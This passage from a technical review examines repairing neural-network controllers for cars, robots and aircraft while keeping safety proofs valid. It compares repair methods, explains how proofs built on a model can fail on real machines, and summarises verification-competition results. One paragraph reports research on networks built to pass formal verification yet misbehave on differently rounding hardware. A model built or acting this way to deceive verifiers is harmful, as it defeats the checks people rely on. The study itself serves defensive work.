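The other methods in the 2025 comparison had no rule against breaking verified regions, and most of them broke some. For the underwater vehicle, the best version of STLGym repaired 81.3 per cent of the failed regions, almost as many as ISAR, but some verified regions were no longer verified after the repair. F-MDP, a related method that adds a small automaton to track the stage of the task, greatly increased the total number of verified regions for the vehicle but also lost some. On the hill, F-MDP repaired up to 27.3 per cent of the failed regions, more than ISAR. The most successful version of STLGym repaired 23.9 per cent there and lost 89.1 per cent of the regions that had been verified.

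Two methods that imitate a safe planner broke none of the verified regions in the underwater task but about 90 per cent of them in the hill task. The hill result is a poor test of imitation because the planner solved only two of 8,173 failing starts and so supplied only 220 training examples.

A guard can also damage good behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested a shield whose prediction errors spoiled 4.9 per cent of the underwater runs that would have succeeded. In the hill task, it intervened wrongly in 41.8 per cent of the successful starts. Both tasks require long predictions with dynamics that are hard to optimise, so the figures are better evidence about this planner than about guards with a verified backup.

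### Editing only where the old policy can be rejoined

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, aim to keep the original policy's outputs unchanged in its feasible set, the states from which that policy stays safe forever. A run that starts in this set under the original policy never leaves it, unless something outside the model disturbs it. If the repair changes no action in the set, every such run stays unchanged.

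The repair acts in what Guan and Li call the recoverable set, which contains the states outside the feasible set from which some sequence of actions can bring the car safely back into it. For a policy that drives well near the centre of its lane, the feasible set might be a strip around the centre line, and the recoverable set the positions further out from which the car can still steer back. Some states are in neither set, even though a safe policy exists for them. In one of Guan and Li's examples, a car on a slip road could continue safely but could not get back to where the original policy works, so their method does not correct the policy there.

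The edited policy has the form

π′(x) = π(x) + g(x)δ(x)

The weights of the original policy π stay frozen. A second network, δ, learns a correction, and the gate g is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 elsewhere. ReachECO's circuit patch has the same structure, but its gate is an exact test of which cell the state lies in.

To find the feasible set, the method starts with all states that are safe at the moment. It then removes every state from which the original policy moves to an unsafe or already removed state, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. For the recoverable set, it gives each state a value G, which is 1 inside the feasible set and 0 in unsafe states. Everywhere else,

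G(x) = β × the highest G that any action can reach at the next step

where β is slightly below 1. A state three steps from the feasible set has a value of β³, and a state with no safe way back has a value of 0. Choosing the action with the highest G therefore takes the car back by the fastest safe route. Guan and Li prove that repeated calculation converges to the correct values. They also prove that the car never enters an unsafe state as long as each disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. A disturbance that throws it further out is beyond the theorem.

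They tested the method on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. A scenario counts as unsafe if the car collides or leaves the drivable area. For comparison, they retrained all the weights of the original policy by ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios broken | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
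| Recoverability policy editing | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 13 of 1,464 (0.9%) | 140 |
| Reinforcement learning | 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 593 of 1,464 (40.5%) | 726 |

The two methods repaired nearly the same number of scenarios, but retraining almost tripled the total number of unsafe ones. Guan and Li's headline figure of a 48 per cent reduction in safety incidents includes only the repairs. With the 13 new failures included, the total fell from 244 to 140, or by 43 per cent.

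Guan and Li's retrained policy is a weak baseline. Like the edited policy, it learned only from scenarios in which the original drove unsafely, but it had no frozen network to fall back on. They mention common remedies, such as penalising departures from the original model, but compare their method only with conventional reinforcement learning. Tappler and colleagues used another remedy, mixing old behaviour into their training data. The 593 broken scenarios are good evidence against retraining on failures alone, but little evidence about more careful retraining.

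The benefit of editing also depends on how often the original policy fails. It failed in 14 per cent of these scenarios, which include many rare and hazardous situations. At the measured rates, editing would cause more failures than it removed if the original policy failed in less than about 1.8 per cent of scenarios. The rate of new failures would probably be lower in easier traffic, where the gate would open less often. But as with the override module that Cheng and colleagues tested, the rate of new failures matters more as the original policy improves.

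### When networks estimate the sets

According to the theory, the edited policy should not cause new failures in scenarios that begin in the feasible set. The 13 new failures are possible because nobody can calculate the exact sets for urban driving, so Guan and Li train one network, F, to estimate whether a state is in the feasible set, and another to estimate G. The gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it closes when F rises above 0.9.

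Some of the error in F comes from the training labels. If a simulated run ends without an accident, every state in it counts as feasible, including the last ones, even though the car might have crashed a second later if the simulation had continued. The network then adds more error. If F is too low in a feasible state, the gate can open and change a safe action, and if F is too high in a dangerous state, the gate stays shut and the fault remains. When F is between 0.3 and 0.9, the gate keeps its current position, so the car's action in a given state can depend on how the car reached that state.

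The problem appears in one recorded scenario, where a car approaches a red light while another vehicle enters from the side. The gate opens at 9.0 seconds and closes at 9.9, when the network predicts that the original policy can take over safely. At 11.3 seconds the other vehicle starts to move, and the gate soon opens again. When Guan and Li removed this second correction, the car crashed. The side vehicle was following a recorded path, so the original policy was probably not safe at 9.9 seconds, despite the network's prediction. If we instead treat the vehicle's start as a new disturbance, then being in the feasible set offers little protection in traffic, where other road users often start to move.

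The gate opened in 5.8 per cent of the scenarios that the original policy completed safely, or about 85 scenarios. When the gate stays closed throughout a scenario, the edited policy is identical to the original, so the 13 new failures are presumably all among those 85, which is about one in seven. Some of the openings may have been justified, since a run can stay safe until the simulation ends and still be heading for a crash.

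On the same safe scenarios, the average driving scores changed by less than half a point on a scale of 0 to 100. The 13 new failures barely affect these averages, so judging by the averages alone, the edit preserved the old behaviour almost perfectly.

### Patches on top of patches

A controller in service for ten years would probably need more than one repair, and the patches can conflict. Suppose one patch adds 0.5 m/s² of braking in region A and another adds 0.3 m/s² in region B. Where the regions overlap, the car gets 0.8 m/s² of extra braking, which neither engineer intended. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), Fu and Li solve this for REASSURE by applying A's patch to both regions and then adding the difference between the patches, here −0.2, in region B. The overlap then gets 0.3. This works because each patch alone makes the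 output meet the same specification. ReachECO avoids such conflicts by solving all its stored requirements together.

In a closed loop, patches can interfere even if their regions do not overlap. For example, a patch for a bend may be safe because the car always reaches the bend at 10 m/s. A later patch on the straight before it may let the car arrive at 14 m/s, a speed the first patch's proof did not cover. After every new patch, engineers have to recheck any run that passes through it, including runs that an earlier repair had made safe.

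ISAR handles accumulation by protecting each repaired region during all later repairs. For the underwater vehicle, the number of protected regions can therefore grow from 141 to 871 in a single session. Each added region rules out more combinations of weights and slows every step of the search. Eventually, no remaining combination may allow another repair, and an engineer would have to enlarge the network or give up some protected behaviour.

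Few experiments test long series of repairs. *Arachne* (2019) describes a tool that searches for small changes to a network's weights, and reports a test of 20 consecutive repairs on an image classifier, of which 15 succeeded. The successful repairs caused no new errors on the images the tool was set to protect, but accuracy still fell from 100 to 98.9 per cent on the training images and from 72.3 to 70.0 per cent on new images. As with ISAR's unclear regions, the losses were on cases outside the protected sample.

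That slow decline may not carry over to controllers, because one run contains many decisions. If a series of repairs changed 1 per cent of a controller's decisions at random, 63 per cent of 100-step runs would contain at least one changed decision. Many of those changes would be harmless, but a single bad one can cause a crash.

For control policies, the closest evidence comes from Lv and colleagues, who made five successive repairs. Every policy still had a certificate afterwards but earned less reward on average. Guan and Li did not repeat their edit. If each round independently broke 0.9 per cent of the safe scenarios and no later round fixed them, ten rounds would break about 8.5 per cent.

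### A test that would settle the question

Settling the dispute between editing and retraining would require a long series of repairs, perhaps 50, to the same control policy, with failures arriving in the same order for every method. The comparison should include a local edit, a gated correction, ISAR and a retraining method that keeps old runs in its training data. After each repair, researchers would record how many states the policy now responds to with a different action, which previously verified regions still pass, and how the average reward has changed.

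They would also need starting states that no method had used for training or protection. Otherwise, a repair could look harmless only because the damage fell outside the sample, as it did on the hill. If about 3,000 previously safe starts were tested and none failed, that would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a series of repairs breaks fewer than one in 1,000 of them.

If careful retraining caused as few new failures as local edits did over the whole series, the main argument for restricting repairs to special controllers would be much weaker. If new failures built up with retraining but not with local edits, engineers would have a strong reason to choose controllers they can patch.

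Gated corrections should also be tested on a system small enough for exact calculation, such as the two-dimensional highway for which Guan and Li worked out the true safety regions. Counting how often the estimated gate opens inside the true feasible set would directly measure how much of the theoretical guarantee holds in practice.

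## Does a proof made on a model hold for the real system?

Even a repair that preserves every certificate is only as good as the certificates. A safety proof has the form "if these assumptions are true, the machine never enters the unsafe set". If one of them is false, the machine can crash while the proof remains mathematically correct. Proofs about closed loops rest on five assumptions:

- The unsafe set includes every outcome that matters.
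- The starting states and surroundings in the analysis cover those the machine will meet in use.
- The model of the dynamics allows for every motion the real machine can make.
- The state that the sensors report is the true state.
- The software on the machine computes the policy that the verifier analysed.

A safety claim can't be stronger than the evidence for these assumptions. If each assumption were false on one trip in 1,000, even a rigorous proof could guarantee safety on only about 995 trips in 1,000.

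### Correct proofs and real accidents

Suppose a repair makes the car in the braking example stop hard at 45 m, and a lorry close behind runs into it. The proof is still correct, because the unsafe set contained only collisions with the obstacle ahead. Some harms are difficult to specify. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write their safety rules in terms of simple sensor readings, such as the distance to an obstacle. They acknowledge that this excludes rules like not putting a glass cup near the edge of a table, because the robot would first have to recognise the cup.

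The real surroundings can also differ from those in the analysis. In the cruise-control proofs of Kresse and colleagues, the car ahead never changes speed. Under that assumption, if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the follower is 8 m behind, it stays safe as long as it holds its speed. But if the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard half a second later, the follower needs 50 m to stop and has only 48 m.

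The same gap can arise in training. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a neural controller that learned to follow a car controlled by a standard traffic model, which rarely brakes hard. Sampling found 538 crashes when that model controlled the lead car and 3,593 when the lead car made emergency stops. A proof restricted to gentle traffic would not cover the emergency stops.

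The clearest case involving sensors is an experiment with a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) verified that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls of a corridor for 7 seconds, using a model that calculated each laser reading from the positions of the car and the walls. Real beams sometimes bounced off shiny surfaces and gave the wrong distance. With those surfaces covered, the verified controllers drove safely in about 90 per cent of runs, and LiDAR faults caused the remaining crashes. With the surfaces uncovered, the car crashed more often. The researchers could reproduce the faults in simulation but could not train a controller that coped with them.

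The software can differ from the verified policy because computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, whereas subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents image-classifying networks that exploit such differences. They passed verification but misbehaved on computers that added numbers in a different order or with different precision. These networks were designed to deceive verifiers, so the result shows that sabotage is possible, not that ordinary controllers often fail this way. The lookup-table controllers that ReachECO repairs largely avoid the problem because they run as exact digital circuits.

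Engineers may also change a network after verifying it, for example by compressing it to fit a small processor. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) points out that compression invalidates the original guarantee, and instead searches for networks that are small from the start. Its networks need at most 7.5 kB of memory and compute an action in about a quarter of a millisecond or less. This speed makes it easier to deliver each action on time, as the proof assumes.

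### When the brakes are weaker than the model

An error in the dynamics can make a repair fail even if every other assumption is true. On the wet road from the earlier example, the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of the model's 5 m/s², so it needs 50 m instead of 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. A verifier that uses the model certifies the state 45 m from the obstacle as recoverable, with 5 m to spare, although the real car is in the losing set. Even if the repaired policy brakes as hard as it can from there, the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

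The earlier barrier certificate for full braking is valid for a car with better brakes, but it fails in the same way on the real car. Its value should stay at −4 until the car stops. Instead, it rises during braking, passes zero after 20 m and reaches 5 at the impact.

The wrong braking limit also leads the engineer to repair the wrong decision. If the policy coasts at 55 m and again half a second later at 45 m, the fault is the first decision, because the real car can no longer stop from 45 m. The model car still can, so an engineer relying on the model repairs the second decision, which is too late for the real car.

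Repairs that change as little as possible are especially sensitive to such errors. The smallest sufficient correction at 45 m left the car with no distance to spare, so even slightly weaker brakes would cause a collision. An engineer who wants a margin has to include it in the unsafe set or the model, because a search for the smallest change will not add one.

### Repairing a policy through a learned model

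Some machines have no reliable equations of motion. A powered prosthesis, for instance, moves with a person whose gait is hard to model. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, use a second neural network to predict the consequences of an action. Their method, SARP, starts from a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. It looks for a new policy π′ that

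- minimises the average of ‖π′(s) − π₀(s)‖², the squared change in the action,
- on condition that g(f(s, π′(s))) ≤ 0 for every recorded state s.

Here f is the predictive network and g measures how far its prediction exceeds a safety limit. If f predicts a heel pressure of 55 N/cm² and the limit is 50, g is 5 and the policy has to change. SARP adds a penalty for predicted violations to the training loss and increases the penalty until no recorded state has a predicted violation. The guarantee therefore covers the predicted pressure in recorded states. The real pressure stays within the limit only if the predictions are accurate enough.

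Majd and colleagues compared SARP with two forms of constrained reinforcement learning on a simulated hospital robot. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits violations during training, and the other method adds a safety layer that corrects the policy's actions. The ranges cover two reward functions:

| Method | Hours in the simulator | Runs that reached the goal | Moments without a collision |
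|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.5 | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| SARP | 3.5 | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| CPO, short training | 3.5 | 74.4–75.0% | 97.2–99.3% |
| Safety layer, short training | 6.5 | 72.1–78.2% | 99.7–99.8% |
| CPO, long training | 18.5–25.5 | 92.6–96.8% | 99.4–99.7% |
| Safety layer, long training | 24.5–33.5 | 90.4–94.1% | 99.9% |

SARP reached the goal most often and needed far less simulation than the long training runs. But it did worse on the safety measure than all but one version of reinforcement learning. After SARP, the robot was in collision 2.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 per cent after long training. One possible reason is that the collision predictor covers only one step ahead, so it may miss mistakes that take longer to cause harm. When the predictor was less than 96 per cent accurate, the robot reached its goal in fewer than 90 per cent of runs.

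In the physical trial, one person walked on a powered lower-leg prosthesis. The predictor forecast limb movement and heel pressure 30 steps ahead. After repair, the measured pressure stayed below the limit, even in a version whose policy received no pressure readings. In a separate test, the ankle angle's rate of change also stayed within its limit.

The trial shows that a limit on predicted pressure can hold for real pressure during ordinary walking. But Majd and colleagues say that tests on more people are needed, and they collected the training data from a healthy person who wore no prosthesis. The pressure limit also covered only four of the 16 sensors, those at the heel, so a gait that put too much pressure on the front of the foot would have satisfied it.

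### What happened on other machines

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 about repaired policies on real machines. Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO only in simulation, and the results for ISAR, Lu and colleagues' repair method, also come from simulation. Zhou and colleagues' repair worked with an approximate model of a car, but again in a simulator.

*ROVER* (2025) includes a physical test of a policy fine-tuned after verification. A small wheeled robot drove through a quarter-size copy of the simulated course at half speed. It reached the goal with both the original and the repaired policy, and its path was smoother after the repair. The robot also turned more often than in simulation. Since the original policy completed the course too, the test does not show whether the repair prevents accidents.

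Corsi and colleagues give better evidence about safety, although they tested a policy guarded by a shield rather than a repaired one. A large model interprets the task, and a small network chooses the action. They verified the small network for 77.1 per cent of its possible inputs and used the shield for the rest. Their indoor robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without it. The safety rules depend on correctly calibrated sensors. With only 18 shielded runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

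Tests on a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, show more directly how a certificate can fail. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a policy on simulated scenarios, test it on new ones, add any failures to the training set and repeat, much as in repair by retraining. When a policy passes, they try to extend the guarantee to a larger range of starting states.

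They compared two of these policies with a linear controller that had a mathematical proof of safety. All three performed similarly in the manufacturer's detailed simulator. On the real aircraft, with a powerful fan blowing at it, the two learned policies completed the course and the linear controller failed. Its proof covered a simplified linear model without wind, so the failure does not contradict the proof.

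Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified starting region indicates how ready a policy is for use. Cao and colleagues later showed in experiments that this indicator can be misleading. They compared small networks that fly the aircraft alone with networks that add a correction to a fixed linear controller. In simulation, the combined design passed verification at all five network sizes, while the network alone passed at three or four, depending on how often it issued commands. The combined design also had larger verified regions on average.

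On the real aircraft, the best network on its own completed the course, while the best combined design crashed at both command rates. Cao and colleagues blame the combined design's fixed controller, which they had derived from an approximate model. In the manufacturer's simulator, which the model matched closely, the combined design had flown better. A patch that adds corrections to an old policy could have a similar weakness if the old policy works only when the model is accurate.

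### Allowing for error in the model

Robust reachability replaces each predicted next state with a set of possible ones. The next state is x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), w(t)), where a is the action and w can be any disturbance in a set W. For the car, W could allow a braking limit anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car would then have to stop coasting 60 m from the obstacle instead of 50 m.

The proof also assumes that W contains every disturbance the car will meet. On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the car would need 200 m to stop. A larger W covers more conditions, but it also enlarges the computed regions, which causes more false alarms and may leave no controller that the verifier can certify.

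Probabilistic certificates allow a small chance of failure instead of requiring safety under every disturbance. One kind adapts the barrier certificate by using a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever entering the unsafe set is then at most the starting value of B, so a starting value of 0.01 limits it to 1 per cent.

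Curcio and colleagues sample scenarios instead. Their certificates give 99 per cent confidence that a policy fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. With a fixed sample size, this takes 459 independent runs without a failure, because a policy that failed 1 per cent of the time would have just under a 1 per cent chance of passing them all. A repair loop that tests many candidates needs a stricter standard for each. If 20 policies that each failed slightly more than 1 per cent of the time took this test, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 18 per cent.

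Both kinds of certificate depend on the disturbances in the analysis having the right probabilities. In training and verification, Curcio and colleagues drew the noise independently at each step, with an average of zero. Such errors partly cancel out, but a wet road weakens the brakes at every step. If the car's braking varied independently by about 1 m/s² every half second, its stopping distance from 20 m/s would typically vary by about 3 m, whereas losing 1 m/s² throughout the stop would add 10 m.

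When the probabilities are unknown, conformal prediction can estimate an error bound from data. Suppose an engineer measures how far the car overshoots its predicted stopping point in 99 test stops, and the 95th smallest overshoot is 3 m. There is then at least a 95 per cent probability that the next overshoot will be at most 3 m. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses such bounds at each step of a learned model's predictions to obtain a probability that the whole run is safe.

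*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) explains that this guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the test cases and the new case makes no statistical difference. If all the test stops were on dry roads, the 3 m bound does not cover a stop on a wet road. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as other reasons a bound may no longer hold.

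A repair can also break this assumption, because a new policy takes the machine to states where the learned model may be less accurate. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) address this by updating the policy in stages and setting a budget for how much the model's error may grow at each stage. They calculate the budget from how strongly a change in the policy affects the machine's path. Without such a calculation, an engineer has to collect new test data with the repaired policy before relying on the bound again.

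### Checking the model during operation

The machine can also measure the model's errors while it runs. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a controller that keeps a queue of recent data and uses it to update the error bound on a learned model. When the measured errors grow, the controller becomes more cautious. The method cannot compare the model directly with the true dynamics, so it must either approximate them or use wider bounds.

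A check of this kind works only if it detects the error while the machine can still avoid the accident. After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the car should be travelling at 17.5 m/s, but with weak brakes it is still travelling at 18. A speed sensor could detect the difference, but a car that began braking at 45 m was already in the losing set. An earlier, gentle test of the brakes might not help, because the car would slow at 2 m/s² whether its limit was 4 or 5. The car would need some other estimate of grip and a policy that drives more slowly when that estimate is poor.

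### Looking for errors in the specification

None of these methods would reveal that the engineer forgot about the lorry. Engineers can look for such omissions by comparing the specification with records of accidents and near misses. Every recorded accident should violate the specification, so a rear-end collision that satisfies it shows that a rule is missing. Engineers can also search for runs that satisfy the specification and ask experienced operators whether any look wrong, such as one in which a car stays safe by never moving.

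Both checks work only if the records contain, or the reviewers think of, the kind of harm that the specification leaves out. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary cars, which have a long accident history, but it is harder to justify for a new kind of machine. Correcting the specification also changes what the verifier has to prove, so a policy certified under the old specification needs a new proof and perhaps another repair.

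### How many hours without a failure?

Field testing a real machine on a real road checks all five assumptions together, including errors that nobody thought to model. That is a reason to rely mainly on field testing, but showing that a failure is rare takes a lot of it.

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so T must be at least 3/r:

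| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed without a failure | One machine running non-stop | 1,000 machines running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test raises the number of runs required from 3/r to about 4.7/r. Corsi and colleagues make a similar argument for verification, noting that systems with "five nines" of reliability need an infeasible amount of testing. If that means success in 99.999 per cent of runs, 3/r gives about 300,000 runs without a failure.

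The calculation itself assumes that the test hours resemble later use, so a summer of testing is little evidence of how the policy performs on ice. It also assumes that the policy stays the same, so after a repair the old hours count only for runs in which the new policy acts like the old one.

Field testing is more practical for checking a proof's assumptions than for measuring the crash rate directly, because every stop provides a measurement of the brakes but very few stops come close to a crash. If the brakes reached 4 m/s² in all of 3,000 representative emergency stops, an engineer could be 95 per cent confident that they fall short in fewer than one stop in 1,000. The proof covers the stops in which the brakes do reach 4 m/s². To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the engineer would also need to know how often emergency stops happen and how likely a crash is when the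 brakes fall short.

### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

Researchers could use a scale-model car to test how far proofs carry over to real machines. They would repair the car's policy, certify it for a stated range of grip, sensor error and delay, and then run the car thousands of times from states close to the losing set, on some surfaces within the stated range and some outside it. Independent instruments would record the car's true position, its grip and the timing of each command to show which assumptions were true in each run.

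A second team should test the same car without seeing the proof. The researchers should also plant some known faults in the original policy. Comparing the two teams would show which faults each approach finds and how many hours each takes. The original policy should go through the same runs as the repaired one, and those runs should be hard enough to make the original fail.

If the car crashed only when the instruments showed a broken assumption, engineers could reasonably rely on the proof and use field tests mainly to check how often the assumptions are true. A crash in a run where all the recorded assumptions were true would mean the proof contained an error or depended on something nobody had listed. If that happened repeatedly, engineers would have to rely more on field testing and make weaker claims about very rare failures.

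## Can repair with proof reach systems of realistic size?

Most controllers that researchers have repaired and then proved safe run machines with two to four state variables. A car that drives by camera receives millions of numbers at each decision. The best verifiers can sometimes handle 12 state variables for a few seconds of motion, so repairing a whole camera-based policy and proving the result safe is unrealistic for now. Proof might still play a part if it only has to cover a small piece of the system.

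### Where the computing time goes

The shapes that a verifier computes usually include some states the machine cannot reach, and this excess can grow with each step. Suppose the possible states form an upright square, the verifier uses only upright boxes, and the machine's motion turns the square by 45 degrees at each step. Each time, the verifier has to enclose the turned box in a new upright box that is √2 times as wide. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the verifier's box is 16 times as wide. More flexible shapes reduce this growth but take longer to compute.

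Smaller boxes also reduce the error. But if the verifier divides the range of every state variable into 10, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by 10:

| State variables | Cells | Time to check every cell once, at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 s |
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32 years |

This is a worst case, because a verifier only needs the cells that the machine can reach from its starting states. The docking controller in which ReachECO changed 3,309 cells has more than 330 million cells, yet the whole process took about an hour.

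Repair adds computation because it has to search for better actions. With 11 candidate actions at each step, there are 1,331 sequences of three actions but about 285 billion sequences of 11 actions. This is why Kresse and colleagues could not use all 11 candidates on their larger cruise-control task. Most failures need a much shorter search. On the task with two obstacles, ReachECO made 1,358 searches one step deep, 88 two steps deep and 7 three steps deep. The number of candidates also grows with the number of motors. A robot arm with seven joints and 11 settings for each has over 19 million combined actions at a single decision.

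### What no algorithm can do in general

Faster computers will not remove every obstacle. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, studied models that combine a finite number of modes, such as "coasting" and "braking", with quantities that change continuously. They investigated which of these models allow an algorithm to always determine whether the system can reach a given set of states.

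Such an algorithm exists for initialised rectangular automata, models in which every variable changes at a rate between limits fixed for each mode. In an example from the 1998 journal version by Henzinger and colleagues, the level of a water tank rises at 1 to 3 cm a second or falls at 2 to 4, depending on a valve. The model may not compare variables with different limits, and it must reset a variable whenever its limits change.

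Slightly more general models make the problem undecidable. Reachability is already undecidable when every variable is an ordinary clock except for one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume without a reset.

The car in the braking example is outside the decidable class because, when it switches from coasting to braking, its speed starts to fall at a new rate but does not jump to a new value. Engineers can still prove that a particular car is safe, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every model of this kind. Sound verifiers avoid this limit by sometimes returning "unknown".

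### How hard is the smallest repair?

When a system has a finite number of states, an algorithm can always find a repair if one exists, but finding the smallest repair can be hard. In *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games*, Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli (2023) study a game in which a player tries to reach a target whatever an opponent does. A strategy fixes the player's move in each state, and it wins if it reaches the target from every state where that is possible. The problem is to decide whether a losing strategy can be made to win by changing its move in at most k states.

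They proved that this problem is NP-complete. An algorithm can check a proposed answer quickly, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof uses the known hard problem of choosing at most k junctions in a road network so that every road has a chosen junction at one end or both. In the corresponding game, the player at each junction can go straight to the target or let the opponent move to a neighbouring junction. The original strategy always lets the opponent move. If two neighbouring junctions both keep that choice, the opponent can go back and forth between them for ever. A repair therefore has to change the strategy for at least one junction on every road, and the smallest repair changes the smallest set of junctions that meets this condition.

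Finding a winning strategy takes only polynomial time, so the difficulty comes entirely from keeping the changes few. Gaillard and colleagues also give a fast method that makes whichever change fixes the most states. It does not always find the smallest repair, but it came close in their experiments.

The theorem is about reaching a target, and it does not make every safety repair hard. Suppose a policy only has to avoid the unsafe set, must do so from every state outside the losing set, and can choose its action in each state separately. The smallest repair then changes the action in exactly the states where the old action is a fault, and an algorithm can find those states in time polynomial in the number of states. This method does not apply if the policy must also reach a goal, as in docking, or if many states share one action, as in ReachECO's cells. Kresse and colleagues cite the theorem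 as a reason to accept a good repair instead of insisting on the smallest.

For large machines, the number of states is a bigger obstacle than NP-completeness. Even an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of states is too slow when there are a trillion.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare closed-loop verifiers each year in a competition called ARCH-COMP, which has a category for machines with neural-network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. These seven problems show the range of results:

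| Problem | State variables | Decisions to cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 30 | Two tools proved both |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 20 | Proof for one, violation for the other |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Two tools proved it |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Three tools found a violation |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof for the full starting region |
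| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | No proof for the full starting region |

The problems and nearly all the results were the same as in 2025. The main change was speed. One tool, JuliaReach, cut its time for a double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The quadrotor has 12, but six of them start at exactly zero. The tool CORA verified it in 33 seconds, while another tool, CROWN-Reach, took 58 minutes and split the starting region into 1,024 parts. A third, JuliaReach, succeeded only after the range of each of the other six variables was reduced to a hundredth of its width.

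The cart has only four variables, but its controller acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA completed a proof after reducing each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which left less than 3 per cent of the original starting region.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on docking to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the dock. That may not be the whole explanation, since ReachECO certified its own docking controllers under a speed limit of this kind.

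Finding a failure is often much faster than proving safety, because one bad run is enough to show that a controller is unsafe. Three tools found such a run for the airplane controller in under 7 seconds. An engineer with a large system may therefore have plenty of counterexamples to guide a repair long before anyone can verify the repaired controller.

Even some of the successful proofs cover only part of the problem. In the aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the pilot can respond to most instructions with any of three accelerations, which allows up to 59,049 sequences over 10 steps. The rules let tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the worst. A proof that relies on either assumption does not cover a pilot who varies the response.

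### From 12 inputs to a camera

A single colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers. The Super Mario policy that Tappler and colleagues repaired uses much smaller images, with 28,224 numbers per decision. Splitting each number's range into a dark half and a bright half would produce 2^28,224 cells, a count with about 8,500 digits.

Most of those cells are images that no camera would record. The images a car's camera can record depend on a smaller set of facts, such as the positions of other vehicles, the weather and the light. A verifier could work with those facts if it had a model of how they produce an image. Ivanov and colleagues had such a model for their racing car's laser sensor, but the model failed on shiny surfaces. A camera model would also have to cover glare, dirt on the lens and unanticipated objects.

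Retraining needs no such model, and developers of large pretrained driving models rely on it, as Tappler and colleagues did for the Mario policy. According to Guan and Li, developers usually fine-tune the driving model, either using preferences between safe and unsafe driving or using reinforcement learning with a reward that discourages collisions. To limit forgetting, they may keep part of the original training objective, train only a small added module, or penalise departures from the original model. Guan and Li point out that these methods give no theoretical guarantee for the closed loop and do not eliminate forgetting.

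Their own method offers a conditional guarantee. The theorem doesn't depend on the model's size or structure, because the original model stays frozen. But the theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and exact knowledge of the feasible and recoverable sets. In urban driving, networks can only estimate these sets.

The guarantee becomes weaker as the system becomes more realistic. ReachECO gives a proof about a model with four variables. Guan and Li give a theorem, but their driving experiments only approximate its conditions. The Mario repair is supported only by test results.

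### Making the controller easier to verify

The navigation problem in the competition shows how much the controller matters. It has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The designers trained one in the ordinary way, on individual states, and the other on whole sets of states, so that small differences in the input would affect its output less.

| Tool | Controller trained on single states | Controller trained on sets |
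|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, starting region in 640 parts | 22 s, starting region in 25 parts |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |

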